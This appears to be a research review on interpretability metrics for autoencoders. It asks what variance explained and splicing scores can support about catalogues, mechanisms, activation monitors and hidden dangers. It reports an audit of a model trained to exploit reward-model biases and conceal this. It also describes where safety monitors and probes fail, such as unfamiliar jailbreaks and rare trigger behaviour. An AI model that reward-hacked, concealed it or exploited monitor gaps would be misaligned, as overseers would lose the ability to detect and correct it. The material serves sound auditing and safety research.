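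| Behaviour | Unexplained variance and sign error | Unexplained variance and regret | SAR and sign error | SAR and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Mary-and-John task | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Unexplained variance is nearly useless as a predictor here, and in the first two rows a worse reconstruction goes with slightly *fewer* sign errors. But the contrast with SAR is less impressive than it looks, because SAR comes from the same fitted formula as the errors it predicts, so some correlation is built in. The experiment also keeps the unexplained part of the activation in place throughout, which removes the most direct way a poor reconstruction could do damage. The result is therefore about combining features, and an autoencoder's unexplained variance could still predict its splicing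 score well.

Another of their experiments separates the measures more cleanly. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with rotated versions that span the same space and add up to the same total, which leaves the reconstruction and the variance explained unchanged. The autoencoder's own features had a lower median SAR than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, though in one case the two were practically equal. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, SAR was 2.2% for the original features and 12% for the rotated ones. So the way an explanation divides up an activation can affect how well it predicts behaviour, even when the variance explained stays the same.

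### Text trained to rebuild activations

Natural language autoencoders, by contrast, learn only from reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them for three Claude models. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer under study, turns the description back into an activation.

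Both copies need a warm start, because a language model isn't trained to take its own middle-layer activations as input words and at first writes nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the lists. At this stage the pair explained about 30 to 40% of the variance.

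The next stage used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer's reward was essentially the negative squared error, so descriptions that led to better reconstructions became more likely. The reconstructor was trained at the same time to reconstruct the original activation more accurately from the verbalizer's text. The verbalizer also had a KL penalty, which helped keep its text readable and was unrelated to the target model's predictions. The target model never ran on a reconstructed activation during training. By the end, the variance explained had risen to between 60 and 80%.

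The descriptions also became more informative. On five tests where the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, scores rose along with the variance explained, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. Throughout training, this autoencoder explained less variance than the two for the smaller Haiku models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the result is a reason not to rank such tools by variance explained.

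The rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly flat through training, while the variance explained about doubled. General statements about the theme were true more often than specific ones. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer generated a claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't name.

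To find out why training doesn't eliminate such mistakes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction got worse. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. A wrong detail about Korean history still indicates to the reconstructor that the passage is about Korean history, so it can earn some reward. The differences were too noisy to show reliably whether a particular claim was true.

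The reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text rather than on a private code between the two models. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly.

### Steering with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description could change what the model writes, but they do not appear to report the standard splicing scores, which measure how much the loss or KL divergence rises when the target model runs on rebuilt activations.

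In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed every rabbit-related word in the description to a mouse-related one, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This worked about half the time. When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were garbled.

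The test closest to splicing replaced the activation completely with the one rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced the rhyme word "mouse", using an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had found the rhyme planning. Both tests concern one token in one poem, so they are far from a splicing score over ordinary text.

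The successes also have a simpler explanation. A vector that represents "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit".

A second test avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention a specific number to say. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

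### An audit where text helped and dictionaries did not

The most practical test was an audit of a model with a hidden flaw. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models used to train chatbots. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to find the root cause: the model had learned of these documented biases and was exploiting them.

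Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of the set-ups. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea that connected them.

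Both tools had learned by reconstructing activations at the same layer, on general text without the invented documents, so the difference can't come from training one on variance and the other on behaviour. It more likely arose because the verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study, while the sparse autoencoder had to learn every feature from general text.

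The verbalizer may therefore have been recalling the study instead of reading it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer can in principle infer things the activation doesn't contain. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which fits earlier work that found the reward-model feature only nearer the middle of the network. Recall alone wouldn't be expected to produce this difference between layers.

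The benefit was also narrow. Agents that could search only the text from the model's first stage of training usually found the invented documents almost at once, and the descriptions gave them no further advantage. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

### What a score of 0.7 means for one sentence

Suppose a natural language autoencoder explains 70% of the variance, and one sentence in a description states that the model suspects it is being tested. The score is averaged over many activations and applies to whole descriptions rather than to single sentences. It means that the reconstructor, using the text and everything it has learned, can predict activations far better than by always guessing their average. The warm start had already reached 30 to 40% by imitating summaries from a model that had never seen an activation, so a good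 part of the 70% may reflect what the input text is about.

A description can score well even if some of its sentences contribute nothing. The reconstructor can also fill in things that no sentence mentions. If a description says only that the text is a French poem, the reconstructor can add whatever usually goes with French poems, and those additions count toward the description's score.

A sentence about suspicion could be right or wrong with almost no effect on the score. Suppose suspicion occurs at one token in 1,000 and shifts the activation there by a vector whose squared length is 1% of the total variance. Describing it perfectly every time would raise the variance explained by 0.001 percentage points. Training on reconstruction therefore barely rewards the verbalizer for getting such a sentence right, however important it is for an audit.

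The unexplained 30% of the variance also matters. It leaves a remainder about 55% as long as the typical distance from the average activation, which could easily include something that the model uses and the text omits.

Two of the tests above can at least target the sentence itself. If deleting the sentence makes the reconstruction worse, it carried some information about the activation, but a false sentence about the right topic can also carry such information. If editing the sentence changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the edited direction affects the output, but the original sentence may still have been wrong about what the model represented.

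A reader can also check whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims are more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, which can be checked directly. For claims that the model suspects a test, they had to rely on indirect checks, such as whether these claims became less common when they made the test more realistic.

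## Which measure a scientific or safety claim needs

Researchers use explanations of activations to support claims of very different strength. The claim that a dictionary lists what a model represents needs different evidence from the claim that a monitor will catch dangerous requests, even if researchers quote the same percentage for both. One of the two scores is a good start for some claims, but neither is much use for others.

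### "We have catalogued what the model represents"

Variance explained comes closer than a splicing score to testing whether a catalogue covers the features a model represents, because a model can represent something without using it in any output that researchers measure. But a catalogue can explain most of the variance and still list the wrong features or leave many out.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. They trained four types of autoencoder, each matched to the data with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries. They measured recovery by how closely each true feature lined up with its nearest dictionary entry.

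When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The score can be so high because some features in this experiment were far more common than others. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 activation in 16 to about 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% supply nearly 60% of the variance. The rarest 1,600 of the 3,200 features supply about 0.7%, so a dictionary could omit them all and lose less than one percentage point.

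Even when every feature was equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, so frequency isn't the only problem. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9%, but it lost this advantage on activations from a real model. The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones.

Nobody has a list of true features for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active entries on Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well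 a single entry identifies a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the entries can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
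| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline claim that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders depends on picking the best baseline for each test. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test. The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to whatever direction training favours, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines are a fairer test, and they do clearly worse on variance and editing, although random directions still do strikingly well at probing.

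Other experiments show good scores without a good catalogue. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often get similar scores on transformers with random weights and on trained ones, both for reconstruction and for how well a written description fits each feature. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions from two training runs match hardly better than random dictionaries do. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that different autoencoder designs recover different concepts from the same data, so the catalogue depends on the design.

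*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends these tools on different grounds, arguing that they are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. A researcher can check a discovery like that on new headlines, however many other concepts the dictionary missed. This defence supports the claim that we have found some things the model represents, which is much weaker than the claim that we have a full catalogue of them.

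To support the stronger claim, researchers could plant known features in a model and count how many common and how many rare ones the dictionary recovers. They should also show that the same entries appear across training runs and that the dictionary performs better than a random one.

### "This explanation accounts for the model's outputs on these inputs"

A splicing test on the stated inputs tests this claim directly. If the KL divergence is low on nearly all of them, it doesn't matter how much variance the explanation covers. The dictionaries that Braun and colleagues trained to match GPT-2's output would pass despite their poor reconstructions.

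The inputs matter as much as the explanation. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They used web text for one and chatbot conversations for the other, and kept everything else the same.

| Trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Rise in loss (nats) |
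|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81% | 96% | 0.39 |
| Web text | Chat | 75% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Chat | Web text | 74% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Web text | Web text | 81% | 97% | 0.28 |

On web text, the chat-trained autoencoder raises loss more than twice as much as the other one, although their loss-recovered scores are 94% and 97%. The percentages make the splices look better than they are because the baseline sets the activations to zero. Even in the first row, where the score is 96%, loss rises by 0.39 nats, which means that the model gives the right token about a third less probability than before, on a geometric average.

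### "This mechanism produces this behaviour"

Both scores apply to an explanation as a whole, so neither shows which part of it is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed mechanism by intervening on it. A successful intervention shows that a direction *can* control the output, but the model may normally produce that output through a different mechanism.

For example, earlier work found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* points out that this leaves two steps poorly understood: how the model computes the refusal signal from the prompt, and how it turns the signal into a written refusal.

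The direction may not be unique either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, but that steering along any of them had about the same effect. Strong enough steering also made the model refuse harmless prompts. If several directions pass the test, passing it isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

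The editing results for frozen decoders raise a similar doubt. In that test, researchers train a mask to choose which dictionary entries to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With 73,728 entries, the mask has many directions to choose from even if they are random, so a dictionary can score 0.55 without capturing how the model stores countries.

Ablation can mislead too. Delisle and Tan showed that deleting a feature can do damage because it breaks a cancellation inside the autoencoder, and Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway.

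To get better evidence, researchers could change each step of the proposed mechanism by an amount that occurs naturally, and state in advance what should happen on new inputs. The swap of France for China in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this form, since one change should alter the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Holding the proposed route fixed should then remove the effect. Random directions fitted in the same way should fail the same tests.

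### "A monitor built on this explanation will detect a given property"

A monitor reads a model's activations and raises an alert when it detects, for example, a harmful request. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard approach as a linear probe trained on labelled activations from one layer. Such a probe works directly on the activations, so researchers should use it as a baseline for any monitor that relies on an explanation.

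In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with "jailbreaks", text that tries to trick a model into complying. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

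The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used the single best autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features worked well on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

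One of their tests directly measures what the reconstruction loses. They trained linear probes on activations rebuilt from every active feature. Compared with a probe on the original activations, performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these figures are differences in AUROC, as they appear to be, the probe on rebuilt activations misorders about 5% of the pairs of unfamiliar prompts, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on the original activations. Testing only on prompts like the training data would have missed nearly all of this loss.

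DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on autoencoders after this and similar results elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement across 113 classification tasks.

Defenders have made several replies. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that probes using a few features from even a perfect autoencoder might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the result of the test on rebuilt activations, where a perfect autoencoder would have lost nothing. Peng and colleagues say that the negative results concern concepts chosen in advance, for which simple methods already work well. In a discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a reader objected that testing a single layer is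 unfair to autoencoders, since the concept might be easier to isolate at another layer. Someone who replied accepted the point but doubted that it would make much difference.

Other results favour autoencoders. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report that autoencoder features beat the model's own activations on safety-related classification tasks. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Goodfire describes probes that look for personal information in text, and claims that those built on autoencoders carried over from artificial to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent confirmation would help. Smith and colleagues also found their autoencoder useful for checking data. It showed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They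 fixed this before training any of the probes they report, and the fix probably helped the linear probe too.

Whether an autoencoder captures a safety-relevant direction can depend on its training text. Kissane and colleagues computed their chat model's refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and tried to rebuild it from dictionary entries. The web-trained autoencoder needed more than 32 entries to do better than a single entry from the chat-trained one. The two autoencoders had differed by only a few percentage points on both scores on chat data, so this gap was hard to predict from either score.

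They think this is because harmful instructions are rare in web text, so giving them an entry does little to improve the autoencoder's performance in training. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data, before the model had any chat training, even rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These results are preliminary. They come from one small model, with one autoencoder per dataset, and concern rebuilding and steering, not detection. Still, anyone who plans to build a monitor on an existing autoencoder should check what text it was trained on.

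The claim needs detection rates and false-alarm rates on the inputs the monitor will meet in use. Ordinary probes can also fail on these inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing designs performed poorly when moved from short to long inputs. False alarms matter a lot when the property is rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will, on average, raise about 100 false alarms and catch 0.9 harmful requests in every 10,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts will be correct.

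### "Nothing dangerous lies in the remainder"

This is the hardest claim to support, and averages are nearly useless for it. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on 1 token in 100,000, perhaps after a particular trigger phrase, and the explanation misses this behaviour completely. Splicing then raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, enough to reduce a probability of 90% to 0.6%. The average loss rises by 5 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00005 nats. The smallest rise in the table for the Qwen autoencoders is 0.28 nats, 5,600 times as large.

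Variance explained does no better. Suppose the behaviour depends on a direction whose variance on those tokens is 100 times the total variance of an average token. That direction still supplies only 100 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1%, of the variance across all tokens. A more typical direction, with 1% of an average token's variance, would supply 0.00001%.

The test data may not include the behaviour. Kissane and colleagues computed their scores on 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 41,000 tokens. That is enough to compare averages, but if the dangerous tokens were scattered at random, a sample of this size would have only a 34% chance of containing one. The chance would be lower if they came in clusters.

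Targeted inputs solve this problem when researchers know what to look for. If half of the test tokens show the behaviour, an account that misses it raises the average loss by 2.5 nats. Researchers can collect such inputs from past incidents, write them by hand or have another model search for them.

Researchers can also list the tokens with the largest KL divergence and read the passages they come from. If 300,000 randomly chosen tokens contain no large error, they can be about 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 1 token in 100,000 of that kind of text. But this doesn't rule out errors that someone could cause by choosing inputs deliberately, because a trigger phrase may never occur in a random sample.

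Researchers can also test the remainder. If the dangerous behaviour disappears when they run the model on rebuilt activations, it depended on something in the remainder. They can then take the remainder from an input that triggers the behaviour, add it to the rebuilt activation for a similar harmless input, and see whether the behaviour appears. If the behaviour persists with the rebuilt activations alone, the explanation contains enough to produce it, though the remainder may also contain enough.

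Researchers can train a probe on the remainder alone to test whether it contains information about, for example, harmful intent. They need to compare this probe with one trained on shuffled labels, because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. If a linear probe finds nothing, the remainder may still contain the information in a more complicated form. Researchers can also train a second dictionary on the remainder, as Engels and colleagues did, and look through its features for anything alarming.

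None of this can prove that the unexplained remainder is harmless. Researchers can say at most that they looked for certain behaviours, using certain methods, and would probably have found any that occurred above a certain rate. That is much more informative for a safety case than "we explain 99% of the variance".

### What variance can flag without a list of behaviours

Variance explained can draw attention to content that nobody thought to test, because, unlike a test of behaviour, it doesn't require choosing an output to measure.

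*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses variance explained to decide when to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in image classification. The method steers with autoencoder features, which may not fit unfamiliar kinds of images. On such images, it checks the unexplained share of the variance and uses the unsteered model if that share is too high. This check needs no labels. It kept most of the gains from steering where reconstruction was reliable and avoided much of the harm where reconstruction was unreliable.

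*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) suggests a related use. If an autoencoder represents one concept poorly and the others as well as before, that concept may be new to it. In one experiment, autoencoders were trained on a small image dataset without its images of tench, a kind of fish. However, the experiment used tench images to select the matching features, so it required knowing what the new concept was.

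For rare content, the error on each token is far more useful than the average error. In the example above, tokens with the direction that has 100 times an average token's variance would be near the top of a list sorted by remainder size, next to any badly rebuilt massive activations. The direction with 1% of an average token's variance would not stand out, because an ordinary remainder often holds 20 or 30% of the variance. A large remainder is therefore a good reason to look closer, but a small one is weak evidence of safety.

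### The five claims compared

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why a high score is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| We have catalogued what the model represents | Recovery of planted features, including rare ones; matches across training runs; a random dictionary for comparison | Common features supply most of the variance, and wrong directions can rebuild it |
| This explanation accounts for the outputs on these inputs | KL divergence from splicing on those inputs, with the worst cases | Small errors can matter a lot to the output, and zeroing is a very weak baseline |
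| This mechanism produces this behaviour | Natural-sized changes to each step, with predictions for new inputs and random controls | The scores grade the whole explanation, and several directions can cause the same behaviour |
| This monitor will detect a given property | Detection and false-alarm rates on realistic inputs, compared with a linear probe | The reconstruction can lose what the monitor needs on unfamiliar inputs |
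| Nothing dangerous lies in the remainder | Targeted inputs, worst-case errors and tests on the remainder | Averages hide rare events |

### What to report with either score

Researchers who report either score should name the model, the layer and the text they tested on, and give the number and length of the passages. They should also state which tokens they left out and what text the explanation was trained on. Their results should cover several training runs and a random dictionary of the same size. They should report the spread of errors across tokens as well as the average, because readers can't work out the spread from the average alone.

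For variance explained, readers also need to know whether the researchers subtracted the mean, pooled the errors and rescaled the activations. The score outside PC1 should appear alongside the total, which massive activations may inflate.

A report of behaviour explained should define the output and give the loss for the original, spliced and ablated networks, along with the kind of ablation. If it uses KL divergence, it should specify which distribution comes first and which positions are included. It should also state whether the researchers added any error terms back.

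All this can fit in a few lines, as in this invented example: "On 3 million tokens of new chat text, the autoencoder explained 81% of the variance at layer 13, and 76% outside PC1. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the loss from 2.10 to 2.49 nats, while mean ablation raised it to 6.30. The KL divergence from the original predictions was above 5 nats on 40 tokens." A reader could work out from this that the loss recovered is 91%, and could ask to see the 40 tokens.
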